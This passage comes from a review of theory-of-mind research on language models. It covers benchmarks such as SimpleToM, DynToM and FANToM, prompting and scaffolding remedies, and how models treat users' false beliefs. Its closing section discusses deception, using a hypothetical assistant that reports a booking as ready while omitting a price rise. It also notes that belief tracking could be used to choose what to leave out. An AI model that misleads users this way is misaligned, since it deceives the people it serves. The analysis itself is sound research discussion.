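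The text never states that Mary missed the mould, so a reader has to know that people can't see into a closed can. Gu and colleagues left out verbs such as "see" and "notice" so that models could not rely on them as cues. Language models wrote 3,600 stories about ten kinds of everyday situation, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid.

The table shows eight of the 21 models tested, including the strongest.

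| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A judgment score of 10%, compared with 50% for guessing, means that Llama-3.1-405B called the person's action unreasonable nine times out of ten. It judged people like Mary as if they knew the hidden fact, although it almost always said they didn't. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview did best, but reasoning did not guarantee a high score. Setting o1 to high effort raised its behaviour and judgment scores by only about a point each.

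The wording of the judgment question may make it harder. In the full question, Mary pays for the chips and doesn't report the mould, which could suggest that she knew about it. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, and accuracy never exceeded 30%, but the alternative questions they list also mention the action Mary didn't take. On a sample of 50 stories, people's accuracy fell much less from one question to the next than the models' did, so the wording can't fully explain the models' drop.

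A more serious limitation is that the main character never knows the hidden fact. The correct answers are always that the person is unaware, will do the ordinary thing and is reasonable to do it. A model that always answered "no" to the first question would get a perfect recognition score. Gu and colleagues left out stories in which the person knows the fact because a model can answer those correctly without considering beliefs. But without some of those stories, a higher score may reflect a change in which answers the model prefers. The same doubt applies to SimToM's gains on ToMi.

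### Reminding a model of its own answer

Gu and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. For the reminder prompt, they first ask the model whether Mary knows about the mould, then include that question and the model's answer before the behaviour or judgment question. Guided chain of thought uses the usual step-by-step instruction and also tells the model to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of. Each cell below gives behaviour accuracy, then judgment accuracy.

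| Model | No help | Reminder | Ordinary chain of thought | Guided chain of thought | Reminder and guided chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5 / 15.3% | 82.8 / 42.2% | 62.8 / 39.2% | 87.4 / 86.7% | 93.5 / 94.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 58.2 / 10.0% | 89.5 / 25.8% | 57.2 / 35.2% | 87.5 / 79.9% | 94.9 / 90.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 / 24.9% | 96.9 / 84.1% | 77.2 / 39.4% | 92.7 / 77.8% | 96.9 / 96.5% |

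Ordinary chain of thought often failed because the model never considered what the person knew. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would worry about the snake and alert animal control. With the guided prompt, it wrote that the neighbour didn't know about the snake and would probably offer to help.

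The reminder contains no new facts about Mary, since it repeats the model's own answer, but it does point the model towards what she knows. Gu and colleagues also tested a hint that gave no answer. They told the model in its system prompt to think about what each person is aware of. This raised behaviour accuracy by 19 to 25 points, compared with 30 to 33 for the reminder, so much of the reminder's benefit may come from the hint that awareness matters. *Jev-ToM* (2026) controls for this by separating the effect of asking a related question from the effect of supplying the predicted mental state.

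A reminder is less useful when the model's first answer is wrong. GPT-3.5 recognised the person's ignorance in only 36.5% of stories, and the reminder raised its behaviour score from 7.6% to 12.2%. The reminder question also has to name the hidden fact. Researchers can supply that fact in a benchmark, but an assistant talking to a user would have to pick it out from everything it knows. Guided chain of thought doesn't require anyone to name the fact, and it worked much better than the reminder on judgment for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B.

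Filtering the story can help with application too, as SimToM's gains on SimpleToM's action questions in the tests of dynamic belief graphs suggest.

### Seven kinds of help on small models

Saxena and colleagues compared a wider range of remedies in October 2026. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-oss-20B on SimpleToM, Hi-ToM, OpenToM and DynToM, though not every method on every benchmark. Besides step-by-step prompts, reminders, SimToM and SymbolicToM, they tried three other kinds of help:

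- A scratchpad lists what to keep track of, such as people, objects and beliefs, and tells the model to resolve conflicts between the facts and each person's belief.
- Answered examples are related questions placed in the prompt with their correct answers.
- Brief weight updates use the same answered questions as training data. The program attaches a small set of extra weights to the top quarter of the model's layers, adjusts them in three steps, has the model answer, and then resets them.

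The weight updates are a short form of fine-tuning. If s_c is the log-probability that the model gives to option c, each step reduces the average over the answered questions of

−log [exp(s_correct) / Σ_c exp(s_c)]

This value falls as the correct option becomes more probable relative to the others. As a control, Saxena and colleagues also trained the extra weights on the stories without answers, which did not improve any model's score on Hi-ToM. Training with answers raised Llama's score by 13 points and GPT-oss's by about 15, but did not change Qwen's.

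Without help, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on recognition, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgment in SimpleToM. These scores average 51.5%, which could be mistaken for guessing. The next table lists behaviour accuracy, then judgment accuracy, for all three models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 50.7 / 74.0% | 28.9 / 26.2% | 69.6 / 3.1% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 46.6 / 74.4% | 32.7 / 38.3% | 71.8 / 8.0% |
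| Reminder | 62.0 / 85.4% | 63.2 / 34.0% | 74.8 / 17.6% |
| Answered example | 60.5 / 45.4% | 66.0 / 14.0% | 73.4 / 26.8% |
| Weight updates | 55.0 / 74.5% | 37.1 / 26.4% | 71.4 / 5.3% |
| Reminder and weight updates | 66.4 / 86.4% | 69.7 / 33.7% | 77.3 / 18.7% |

Most of Llama's improvement on behaviour came from the reminder, which raised its score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Adding weight updates brought the score to 69.7%. An answered example worked about as well as the reminder on behaviour, raising Llama's score to 66.0%, but it lowered Llama's judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. It also sharply lowered Qwen's judgment score.

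Each answered example on SimpleToM was a behaviour question, and its correct answer was always what an unaware person would do. If the example had taught Llama and Qwen to take a person's ignorance into account, their judgment scores should have risen as well. They may instead have learned to pick the more ordinary-looking action. GPT-oss's judgment score did rise, and it rose more, to 42.2%, when the example came from a different kind of scenario. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that this test can't rule out a mere shift in the model's preferred answers.

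The unaided scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Gu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write its answers, and it got 23.4% of the judgment questions right. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options and report 74.0% for the same model. Llama-3.1-8B instead scored higher in the first study, with 54.6% against 26.2% in the second. The difference for Qwen is larger than any gain in the table, so a small model's gap between recognition and application is not a fixed property of the model.

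### SimToM and SymbolicToM in this comparison

Saxena and colleagues tested SimToM and SymbolicToM only on Hi-ToM and OpenToM. Each cell gives accuracy on Hi-ToM and then on OpenToM.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 40.7 / 40.5% | 41.4 / 42.5% | 32.6 / 35.6% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 42.6 / 41.0% | 38.8 / 41.6% | 32.7 / 31.5% |
| Scratchpad | 43.8 / 40.4% | 43.0 / 45.8% | 34.8 / 35.8% |
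| SimToM | 38.8 / 45.6% | 41.8 / 48.1% | 31.7 / 34.4% |
| SymbolicToM | 43.0 / 42.7% | 47.5 / 48.8% | 25.7 / 28.9% |
| Answered examples | 60.6 / 60.4% | 60.3 / 56.4% | 39.5 / 28.9% |
| Weight updates | 40.7 / 40.5% | 54.4 / 43.1% | 47.3 / 36.0% |

SimToM raised Qwen's and Llama's OpenToM scores by 5 to 6 points but made almost no difference on Hi-ToM. SymbolicToM raised Llama's score by about 6 points on each benchmark and lowered GPT-oss's by about 7. These gains are far smaller than the best gains in the original papers.

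The study does not strictly replicate either method. In the original SimToM, the second prompt contains only the filtered story. Here, the model writes notes on who observed what, and the second prompt contains both the notes and the full story. Wilf and colleagues had already found that a version of SimToM that kept the full story in the input did worse than no method at all. The notes were also limited to 192 tokens, roughly 150 words, which is very little for a Hi-ToM story with several characters and many moves.

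The study's version of SymbolicToM uses only prompts. The model writes its own belief tracker, then answers with both the tracker and the full story in its context. No program maintains the belief graphs, selects the right one or turns a nested question into a plain one. The study therefore tests both methods without the step that hides events a character missed from the model.

Likelihood scoring changes the test further. An option's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and every token lowers the sum, so longer options are at a disadvantage. The step-by-step prompt and the scratchpad also seem to have had little chance to work, because the program scores the options straight after the instruction, without first letting the model write out its reasoning. GPT-oss-20B is a reasoning model, so the results probably understate what it can do in normal use.

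The large gains from answered examples on Hi-ToM and OpenToM came mostly from information about the story being tested, which nobody would have for a new question. The examples were up to four answered questions about the same story, and those answers can give away relevant facts. When Saxena and colleagues took the examples from other stories, Llama scored 42.5% on Hi-ToM, only about a point above its unaided score, and Qwen's score on OpenToM fell from 60.4% to 42.3%.

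### Beliefs that change over five scenarios

*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DynToM, which tests whether models can follow mental states that keep changing. In SimpleToM, by contrast, a person's ignorance lasts for two sentences. In one set of five DynToM scenarios, Henry, a hotel employee, becomes suspicious of some guests, then learns that they are on a scavenger hunt, and later catches a member of staff manipulating the inventory records. A model may be asked what Henry believes in the first scenario, or how his belief changes over all five. The wrong options include beliefs he holds in other scenarios.

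In tests by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 80.9% on questions about beliefs within one scenario but 44.5% on questions about how beliefs changed between scenarios. People scored 83.8% and 77.6%. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-4o's overall score from 64.0% to 61.1%. Models often analysed each scenario at length but never compared the scenarios.

They also grouped each question about a change with the questions about the states it depends on. GPT-4o answered every question correctly in 13–17% of the groups. In another 13–18%, it identified every state correctly but got the change wrong, so it failed on the change in about half the groups where it had all the states right. Some of its errors were due to the length of the text. In a version with seven scenarios, its accuracy on changes between the third and fourth was 26%, and deleting the later scenarios raised it to 47%.

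Saxena and colleagues ran an oracle test on the same problem. Before each question about a change, they gave the model a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for all five scenarios. The results below show overall accuracy, where chance is about 14%.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 35.7% | 19.7% | 13.0% |
| Table filled in by the model | 38.4% | 20.8% | 14.3% |
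| Correct table | 42.2% | 22.0% | 14.5% |
| Answered examples | 39.9% | 32.6% | 13.3% |

Correct tables helped very little, though the overall scores may understate their effect because about 28% of the questions ask only about a single state. If the models answered those without the table, accuracy on questions about change rose from 37.8% to about 47% for Qwen and from 15.9% to about 19% for Llama.

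This contrasts with SimToM's oracle test, in which few errors remained after people filtered the stories by hand. With a filtered Sally-Anne story, the model has to do little more than read off a location. With DynToM's table, it still has to compare several states and work out how one led to another, because the table doesn't list causes.

The result is still weak evidence that the models lack the ability to reason about change. GPT-oss stayed near chance in every condition, which could be due to the scoring method as much as to its reasoning. Llama did better with up to four answered questions about single states than with a table containing all twenty correct states. It evidently had trouble using the table, so the test doesn't isolate that ability.

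*Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much higher score, 96.48% on 1,420 DynToM questions, for another system, which explicitly models how a person's mental states develop. This figure needs independent confirmation because it comes from the system's developers, covers only a small part of the benchmark, and is far above the 77.7% that people scored overall.

### Missing ability or unused ability

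Saxena and colleagues give two possible explanations for the gap. Models may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action, or they may have the relevant knowledge but not use it consistently. The difference matters in practice because better prompts can only bring out abilities a model already has.

The strongest evidence for an unused ability comes from the larger models on SimpleToM. With guided chain of thought and the reminder, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 90% on both behaviour and judgment. Neither prompt adds any facts about the story. The reminder's effect on Llama-3.1-8B also suggests an unused ability for behaviour, but not for judgment, where the model stayed well below chance.

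DynToM provides the best evidence that models lack an ability, because they failed there even when given the correct states. Low judgment scores also fit this explanation. A model that had only overlooked Mary's ignorance should do well once the prompt includes a reminder, yet GPT-4o got only 42.2% right with one. But guided chain of thought raised that score to 86.7%, so the reminder's failure doesn't show that GPT-4o was incapable of the judgment.

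Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the models lack the knowledge or fail to use it. They point out that improvement with help does not prove that a model already had the knowledge, and that failure with a few methods does not prove that it lacked it. For the larger models and short stories, it seems more likely that the models had the ability but didn't use it. The DynToM results for small models don't show which explanation is right, and neither SimpleToM study includes a model released in 2026.

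Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the ability to track beliefs. A person who reads about Mary considers what she knows without being told to. If noticing that her knowledge matters is part of understanding other people, a model that needs the hint lacks part of that understanding, even if it reasons correctly afterwards. This matters less to someone building an assistant, because a scaffold can give the hint every time.

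A hint may not be enough when the model itself has to act. *EnactToM* (2026) tested models as agents that had to coordinate with others. On its hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of questions about beliefs correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. Coordination also requires planning, so not all of that difference is a failure to use beliefs. *DialToM* (2026) describes a similar gap on the RecToM benchmark, which is unrelated to Lei and colleagues' method of the same name. *Position* (2024) describes the opposite pattern in a trained reasoning model, which adapted well to its partners in games but did worse on direct tests of what it understood about them.

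## Belief tracking in conversations, 2023 to 2026

Most of the tests described so far use stories, in which a narrator reports events and people's beliefs depend mainly on what they saw. In a conversation, people learn things by hearing them, so to work out what someone knows, a reader has to track who was there when each thing came up and whether anyone repeated it for those who missed it. A story's narrator may state that a character did not see an event, but a transcript has no narrator and may show only that someone went to get a coffee and came back a few minutes later.

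A live conversation also makes the model a participant, whereas on nearly all benchmarks it reads a complete text and answers questions about the people in it. If Sally asks an assistant where to look for her ball, the assistant must infer her beliefs mainly from what she writes, and its answer will change them. Perspective filtering has little to remove from the conversation, because Sally has read all of it. Anything she doesn't know is outside it, in what the model learned in training, its hidden instructions or its search results. Neither SimToM nor PercepToM has a step for such information.

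### How FANToM tests who knows what

Many of the conversation results in earlier sections come from *FANToM*. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) had an OpenAI model write its 256 conversations of small talk between people who have just met. People leave and join as the topic shifts. GPT-4 then listed what a person had missed and wrote questions about it.

In one conversation, Kailey goes to get a coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever, and nobody repeats this when Kailey returns. The researchers ask three kinds of question:

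- **Belief.** What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? She doesn't know.
- **Answerability.** Who knows the correct answer to the question of what breed Linda's dog is? The prompt doesn't give the breed, so the model has to find it before working out who heard it.
- **Information access.** Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? The prompt now gives the fact, so only the second step is left.

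The answer to the last two questions is Linda, David and Sally. The model answers the belief question once in its own words and once by choosing between two options. The wrong option shares more words with the conversation than the right one, so a model that simply matches words will choose wrongly. For the other two questions, the model lists the people and also says yes or no for each person.

All of these questions depend on who heard about the dog, so a model that kept track of this should get them all right. The researchers therefore also report a strict "All" score, in which a set of questions counts only if the model answers every one correctly, excluding the belief question it answers in its own words. The table shows results on the relevant part of each conversation.

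| | Belief, two options | Answerability, list | Information access, list | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.3% | 37.8% | 36.4% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 80.6% | 51.1% | 63.6% | 26.6% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 30.5% | 17.2% | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 93.4% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 53.7% |
| Humans | 93.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 87.5% |

Chain of thought doubled GPT-4's strict score but left it far below the human score. The prompting mainly stopped models from listing people who hadn't heard the information, but it also made most models leave out more people who had. Increasing o3-mini's reasoning effort later led to a similar trade-off on ToMi.

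Fine-tuning raised scores more. Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model, matched the human score on the belief question after training on FANToM conversations about other topics, but it still failed almost half of the sets. Scores also fell when models had to find the relevant part of the full conversation, with GPT-4 scoring 15.4% using chain of thought. GPT-4 was also an unstable baseline. When Kim and colleagues reran the June 2023 version in October, its strict score with chain of thought fell from 26.6% to 14.8%.

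The human figure of 87.5% is the strict score; an average over single questions would be above 90%. Yi and colleagues compare PDDL-Mind's FANToM score with the same 87.5%. If PDDL-Mind's score is an average over single questions, the gap between PDDL-Mind and people is wider than it looks.

The human score is also uncertain. Eleven computer science students answered 32 sets in total, so their true strict score could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. Their task was also easier than the models', because the researchers left out the yes-or-no questions as redundant. Still, the students' mistakes look different from the models'. If each set had one question of each kind, the students gave eight wrong answers, all in four sets. When they followed a conversation, they answered every question about it correctly, whereas a model could get one question right and fail another that depended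 on the same fact.

### Frontier models on FANToM in 2026

In 2026 one researcher tested newer models on 174 of FANToM's question sets, sampled to keep the same mix of question types and lengths. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, at 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60%. The researcher compared this with the 12.3% GPT-4 scored without chain of thought. Compared with the 26.6% GPT-4 scored with chain of thought, the best score has risen by about 41 points in three years. The newer models did best on the belief question with two options and were still clearly worse than the students at listing who knew a given piece of information.

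Some errors were familiar. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in a village in Ecuador changed his priorities, and Nathaniel joins afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as knowing about it because Josue had told the group.

Other errors went in the opposite direction and made the lists too short. GPT-5.5 left a man called Cash off a list of people who knew a piece of information, even though he was there when another person responded to it. The model seems to have required an explicit sign that he had taken it in. A filter or prompt that makes a model assume ignorance more readily would fix the error about Nathaniel but make the one about Cash more likely.

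A few of FANToM's answers are open to dispute. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina joins, says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. FANToM's answer is no, because Nina wasn't there. A model answered yes, because Collin has apparently mistaken her for Elena, which seems at least as good an answer. The problem probably comes from the prompt that produced the conversations, which describes anyone who joins as coming back. Scoring only the final answer cannot distinguish a failure to track who was present from a different but reasonable reading of who was who.

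The rerun is the only evidence here on such recent models, and nobody has replicated it. It also used a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, for scoring instead of the original word matching and text similarity, so some of the gain since 2023 may come from the change of grader. With 174 sets, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points. The gap to the students is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

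The rerun tested no prompting or scaffolding methods, but ThoughtTracing's gain on GPT-4o's strict score suggests that a scaffold might also help the models in the rerun give consistent answers.

### When the user is the one with the false belief

FANToM tests whether models can track gaps in a character's knowledge, but an assistant often has to track gaps in its user's knowledge. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called KaBLE to test, among other things, whether a model acknowledges what its user believes. The user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, even if X is a false claim such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia."

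*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), the published version of the study, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2% of users' true beliefs but only 64.4% of their false ones. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the rate fell from over 90% for true beliefs to 14.4% for false ones. Models often corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief, according to Nature Asia's 2025 press release of the same title.

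The same models did much better when the false belief belonged to someone other than the user. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that the newer models averaged 95% on third-person false beliefs and 62.6% on first-person ones. Nearly all the benchmarks for prompts and scaffolds test third-person beliefs, so a good score on them is weak evidence about how a model treats a mistaken user.

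KaBLE's question is about as simple as a belief question can be, since the user has just stated the belief. DeepSeek-R1 could answer much harder ones, including all the Sally-Anne stories in de Haan and colleagues' tests, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain its 14.4% score on this question. A follow-up study suggests a different cause.

### Telling the model not to check the facts

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, propose that when models are asked whether the user believes X, they instead check whether X is true. The researchers asked ten open models KaBLE's question in 18 wordings, such as "I think", "I was told" and "I am 80% confident".

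When the user said "I believe", models were 28 points less accurate on false claims than on true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the difference was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", models were instead 14 points less accurate on true claims. A user who doubts a true claim is mistaken, so in all three cases models did worse when the user was wrong.

The user's stated confidence also affected accuracy. The five largest models acknowledged at least 73% of false beliefs when the user claimed to be between 0% and 80% confident. When the user claimed to be 100% confident, the models' accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points. This is a problem for an assistant, since recognizing a user's false belief matters most when the user is certain of it.

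Nguyen and Salim had another language model classify a sample of the tested models' chains of thought. In about 43% of them, the model fact-checked the claim. When the claim was false, models answered correctly 25.1% of the time if they fact-checked it and 75.8% of the time if they didn't. This is only a correlation, so the researchers then added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table gives average accuracy on false claims.

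| What the user writes | No instruction | Checking required | Checking permitted | Checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |

Forbidding models to check the claim raised accuracy by 24 to 32 points, and requiring them to check it lowered accuracy by 8 to 21 points. This is good evidence that checking the claim causes many of the errors. It also shows again that models have abilities they don't use unprompted, as with the larger models' judgments about Mary and the mouldy chips.

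The score may overstate the gain because the correct answer to every question in the test is yes, so an instruction that made the models more agreeable in general would also raise it. Nguyen and Salim shuffled the order of the options, which rules out a preference for the first one but not a preference for "yes". They suggest that later work test questions where the correct answer is no, such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" They also acknowledge that the instruction could suppress legitimate corrections. If a user wrongly believes that two medicines are safe together, for example, a good reply would recognize the belief and correct it.

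They also tried to reduce the model's attention to the claim directly while it wrote its answer. For the tokens of the claim, the program changed the attention formula from the first section to

exp(q·k/√d + α), with α below zero

An α of −2 multiplies each claim token's share by about 0.14 before the weights are rescaled. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71%. The model's accuracy when asked whether the same false claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%, so it had not simply become more likely to say yes. But the method had little or no consistent effect on the other nine models. The instruction works better and, unlike this method, doesn't require access to the model's internals.

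All of this took place in a single turn. Nobody has tested whether the instruction still works after twenty messages about other things.

### Beliefs that a user used to hold

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) examined whether models can still report what someone believed before changing their mind during a longer conversation. The researchers had two copies of a Llama model play roles such as customer and restaurant manager. Each copy wrote a private thought before every remark, and the researchers planned when one of the copies would revise a belief.

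In an example from the DToM-Track benchmark, Alex wants a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes that the restaurant takes same-day bookings. In the fourth turn, he learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. The questions cover what he believed before the change, what he believes now and when he changed his mind. Each question has four options, so chance accuracy is 25%.

| Model | Current belief | Earlier belief |
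|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.3% | 40.9% |
| Mistral Large | 65.7% | 40.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 64.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.0% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.9% | 12.1% |
| Average | 63.9% | 27.7% |

Models could usually tell when the belief had changed (67.5% on average) but could rarely say what it had been before. The two smallest Llama models scored well below chance on earlier beliefs, which suggests that they often chose the new belief instead. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to recency bias in people, the tendency of recent information to crowd out older information. DynToM found that models were similarly weak on questions about how beliefs change across scenarios.

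The problem persists in larger models, as the researchers conclude, but it seems to shrink. The difference between current and earlier beliefs was 46 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B. All six models are small or old by the standards of 2026, and none is a reasoning model. There are no human scores, so it is unclear how hard the questions are.

An assistant needs to know its user's earlier beliefs to understand what the user has already done. If Alex told his guests to come tonight when he still thought he could get a table, the assistant should remind him to call them. The researchers only asked direct questions and didn't test any prompting method or scaffold. TimeToM's timeline and PDDL-Mind's state trace seem well suited to this problem because both keep earlier states. SymbolicToM would be a poor choice without changes because its program deletes outdated edges,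 so it would lose what Alex used to believe.

### Recording beliefs from real team talk

Every method that keeps a record must first extract that record from the text. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, SIGDIAL 2026) tested this step on spontaneous speech between people. In the recordings, a searcher looks for coloured boxes in a building while a director guides them by audio link, using a deliberately incomplete map. The speakers hesitate, correct themselves and refer to things that the transcript doesn't explain.

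Three models read the transcripts of six such dialogues, totaling 1,142 utterances. After each utterance, they recorded what the searcher and the director believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Two students did the same from the transcripts. Two annotators made the reference version using both the transcripts and video from the searcher's head camera. A language model then compared each record with the reference. The table shows the total number of discrepancies it found across the six dialogues.

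| Type of discrepancy | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two people's recorded beliefs conflict | 181 | 931 | 813 | 958 |
| Something is missing from the record | 394 | 930 | 1 | 383 |
| Nothing in the reference supports the entry | 645 | 1,510 | 446 | 233 |
| The entry is wrong | 18 | 25 | 5 | 3 |

Models added far more unsupported beliefs than the students did. For example, a model might record that the searcher now intends to follow the director's instructions when the searcher's intention has not changed. Such entries are often plausible and so hard to spot, and a scaffold that answers from the record would treat them as facts.

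The totals are a poor basis for ranking the models. Each model judged its own record, and Claude also judged the students'. When the researchers checked the judgments for one dialogue by hand, they found that 88% of the discrepancies o3-mini reported were real, compared with 73% of those Claude reported in its own record and 52% of those it reported in the students'. Conflicting beliefs aren't necessarily mistakes, since a director with a faulty map may well disagree with the searcher about where a box is. The reference also includes details visible only on video, which no reader of the transcript could have recorded.

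Kowalyshyn and Scheutz tried several kinds of prompt before the main experiment, including chain of thought and giving the model a persona. Their final instructions, with rules and worked examples, did best, but the results only compare models using that prompt and don't show how much it helped. The researchers expect a map of the building to reduce unsupported entries, but this remains untested.

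### Predicting where a conversation will go

*DialToM* also uses conversations between people, taken from counselling, emotional support and attempts to persuade someone to donate. In the first task, the model must identify what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, and how much they trust the other person. In the second, the model sees only a description of these mental states and must choose which of four continuations of the conversation fits them.

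GPT-5 scored 93% to 95% on the first task, depending on the type of conversation, and 15% to 17% on the second, where chance is 25%. Most of the 14 models showed the same pattern. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 80% to 87% on the second task.

Scores below chance mean that the wrong options attracted the models, as the researchers intended. When they replaced those options with continuations from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score on counselling dialogues rose to 95%. The questions have defensible answers, since a professional counsellor got all 20 in a sample right and a second expert got 80%, as did Gemini 3 Pro. But an assistant in a real conversation can use the conversation itself, and models improved steadily as the researchers restored it. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how these models reason from an isolated description of someone's mind than of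 how they would act in a live conversation.

The researchers tested one form of help: they gave two weaker models the reasoning that a stronger model had written for the same question, after masking any mention of the answer options. On the counselling dialogues, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning raised Mistral 24B's score from 5.9% to 60% and Mistral Nemo's from 6.6% to 49%. GPT-5's reasoning raised their scores only to 7% and 12%.

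*DialToM* presents this as evidence that Gemini's way of reasoning can be passed on. But the reasoning still explains why some continuations fit and others don't, so the weaker models may only have followed it to the stronger model's choice. This simpler explanation would fit the results as well, because Gemini's choice was usually right and GPT-5's was usually wrong. Showing that the weaker models had learned a method would require giving them Gemini's reasoning on some questions and testing them on others. As it stands, the technique needs a stronger model to work through every question first, and anyone who has that model could just use its answer.

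### Whether the gains reach live dialogue

Several scaffolds, including PDDL-Mind, clearly help on conversations that a model reads as an observer. But FANToM's conversations suit such methods because a language model wrote them, the participants start as strangers, and people usually announce when they leave and return. In a real group, someone may be present but not listening, or may later learn from a friend what they missed.

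There is much less evidence on models that take part in the conversation. For a user's own beliefs, the only large gain comes from a single instruction, tested in single-turn prompts on questions whose answer is always yes. The studies of KaBLE, DToM-Track and team dialogue did not test SimToM, a belief graph or an executed record of events. A stored record would probably help with earlier beliefs, where models mostly seem to lose information that the text contains. It is less likely to help with the user's false beliefs, because the belief is already in the text and the model answers a different question from the one asked.

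Live use also creates errors that a finished transcript can't reveal. If an assistant wrongly records that Sally knows her ball has moved, it will not tell her, and she may never write anything that exposes the mistake. On a benchmark, the same error makes one answer wrong but doesn't change the conversation. To measure the effect, researchers would need to have people talk to a model with and without the scaffold and separately report their beliefs during the conversation.

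## Whether better belief tracking makes a model less deceptive

A true remark can leave a listener with a false belief, as Anne's remark about the basket did with Sally. A speaker who wants to avoid misleading people therefore has to track what they believe. If that is right, a model that tracks its user's beliefs better should mislead the user less often.

The argument is about accidental misleading, and philosophers disagree about whether that counts as deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) reviews the competing definitions. The traditional one, causing someone to believe what is false, also covers honest mistakes, so some philosophers add that the speaker must intend the false belief. Others widen it to include sustaining a false belief, or saying nothing while someone continues to hold one. An assistant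 that has no idea what its user thinks cannot intend to deceive that user. Poor belief tracking therefore makes deception less likely on the strict definition but is a cause of deception on the wider ones, even though the user ends up with the same false belief in both cases.

### A booking whose price has changed

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an assistant to reserve a €120 hotel room and then goes to lunch. The booking tool reserves the room but reports that the price is now €150. The assistant writes, "Your booking is ready." The sentence is true, but the user, who last saw €120, will probably pay without checking.

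A perspective filter like SimToM's or PercepToM's would divide the assistant's information like this:

| Information | Has the user seen it? | What the user thinks |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for a room at €120 | yes | correct |
| The price is now €150 | no | €120, which is false |
| The reservation has an internal code | no | nothing |

The filter hides both the new price and the code from the user's view, but only hiding the price leaves the user with a false belief. A program could tell the two cases apart by asking the same question about the filtered text and the full record. "What does the room cost?" gets €120 from the filtered text and €150 from the full record, and the mismatch shows that the user is mistaken. A question about the code gets "unknown" from the filtered text, which shows only that the user hasn't heard of it.

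The assistant still has to judge that €30 matters to the user, and then mention it before the user pays. SimpleToM showed that models often recognise what a person doesn't know but fail to use that information. The assistant may also have instructions to complete as many bookings as possible, in which case it can use the mismatch to decide what to leave out.

A simpler rule, reporting every price change, would also work here without the assistant needing to know what the user believes. But that rule only covers errors that someone has anticipated. It would not correct a user who wrongly assumes that breakfast is included, because nothing about breakfast has changed. Reporting everything the tool returned would cover that case but could make the price hard to notice. Belief tracking is most useful when there is too much information to report and the assistant must choose what to disclose.

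### Measuring how far a speaker misleads a listener

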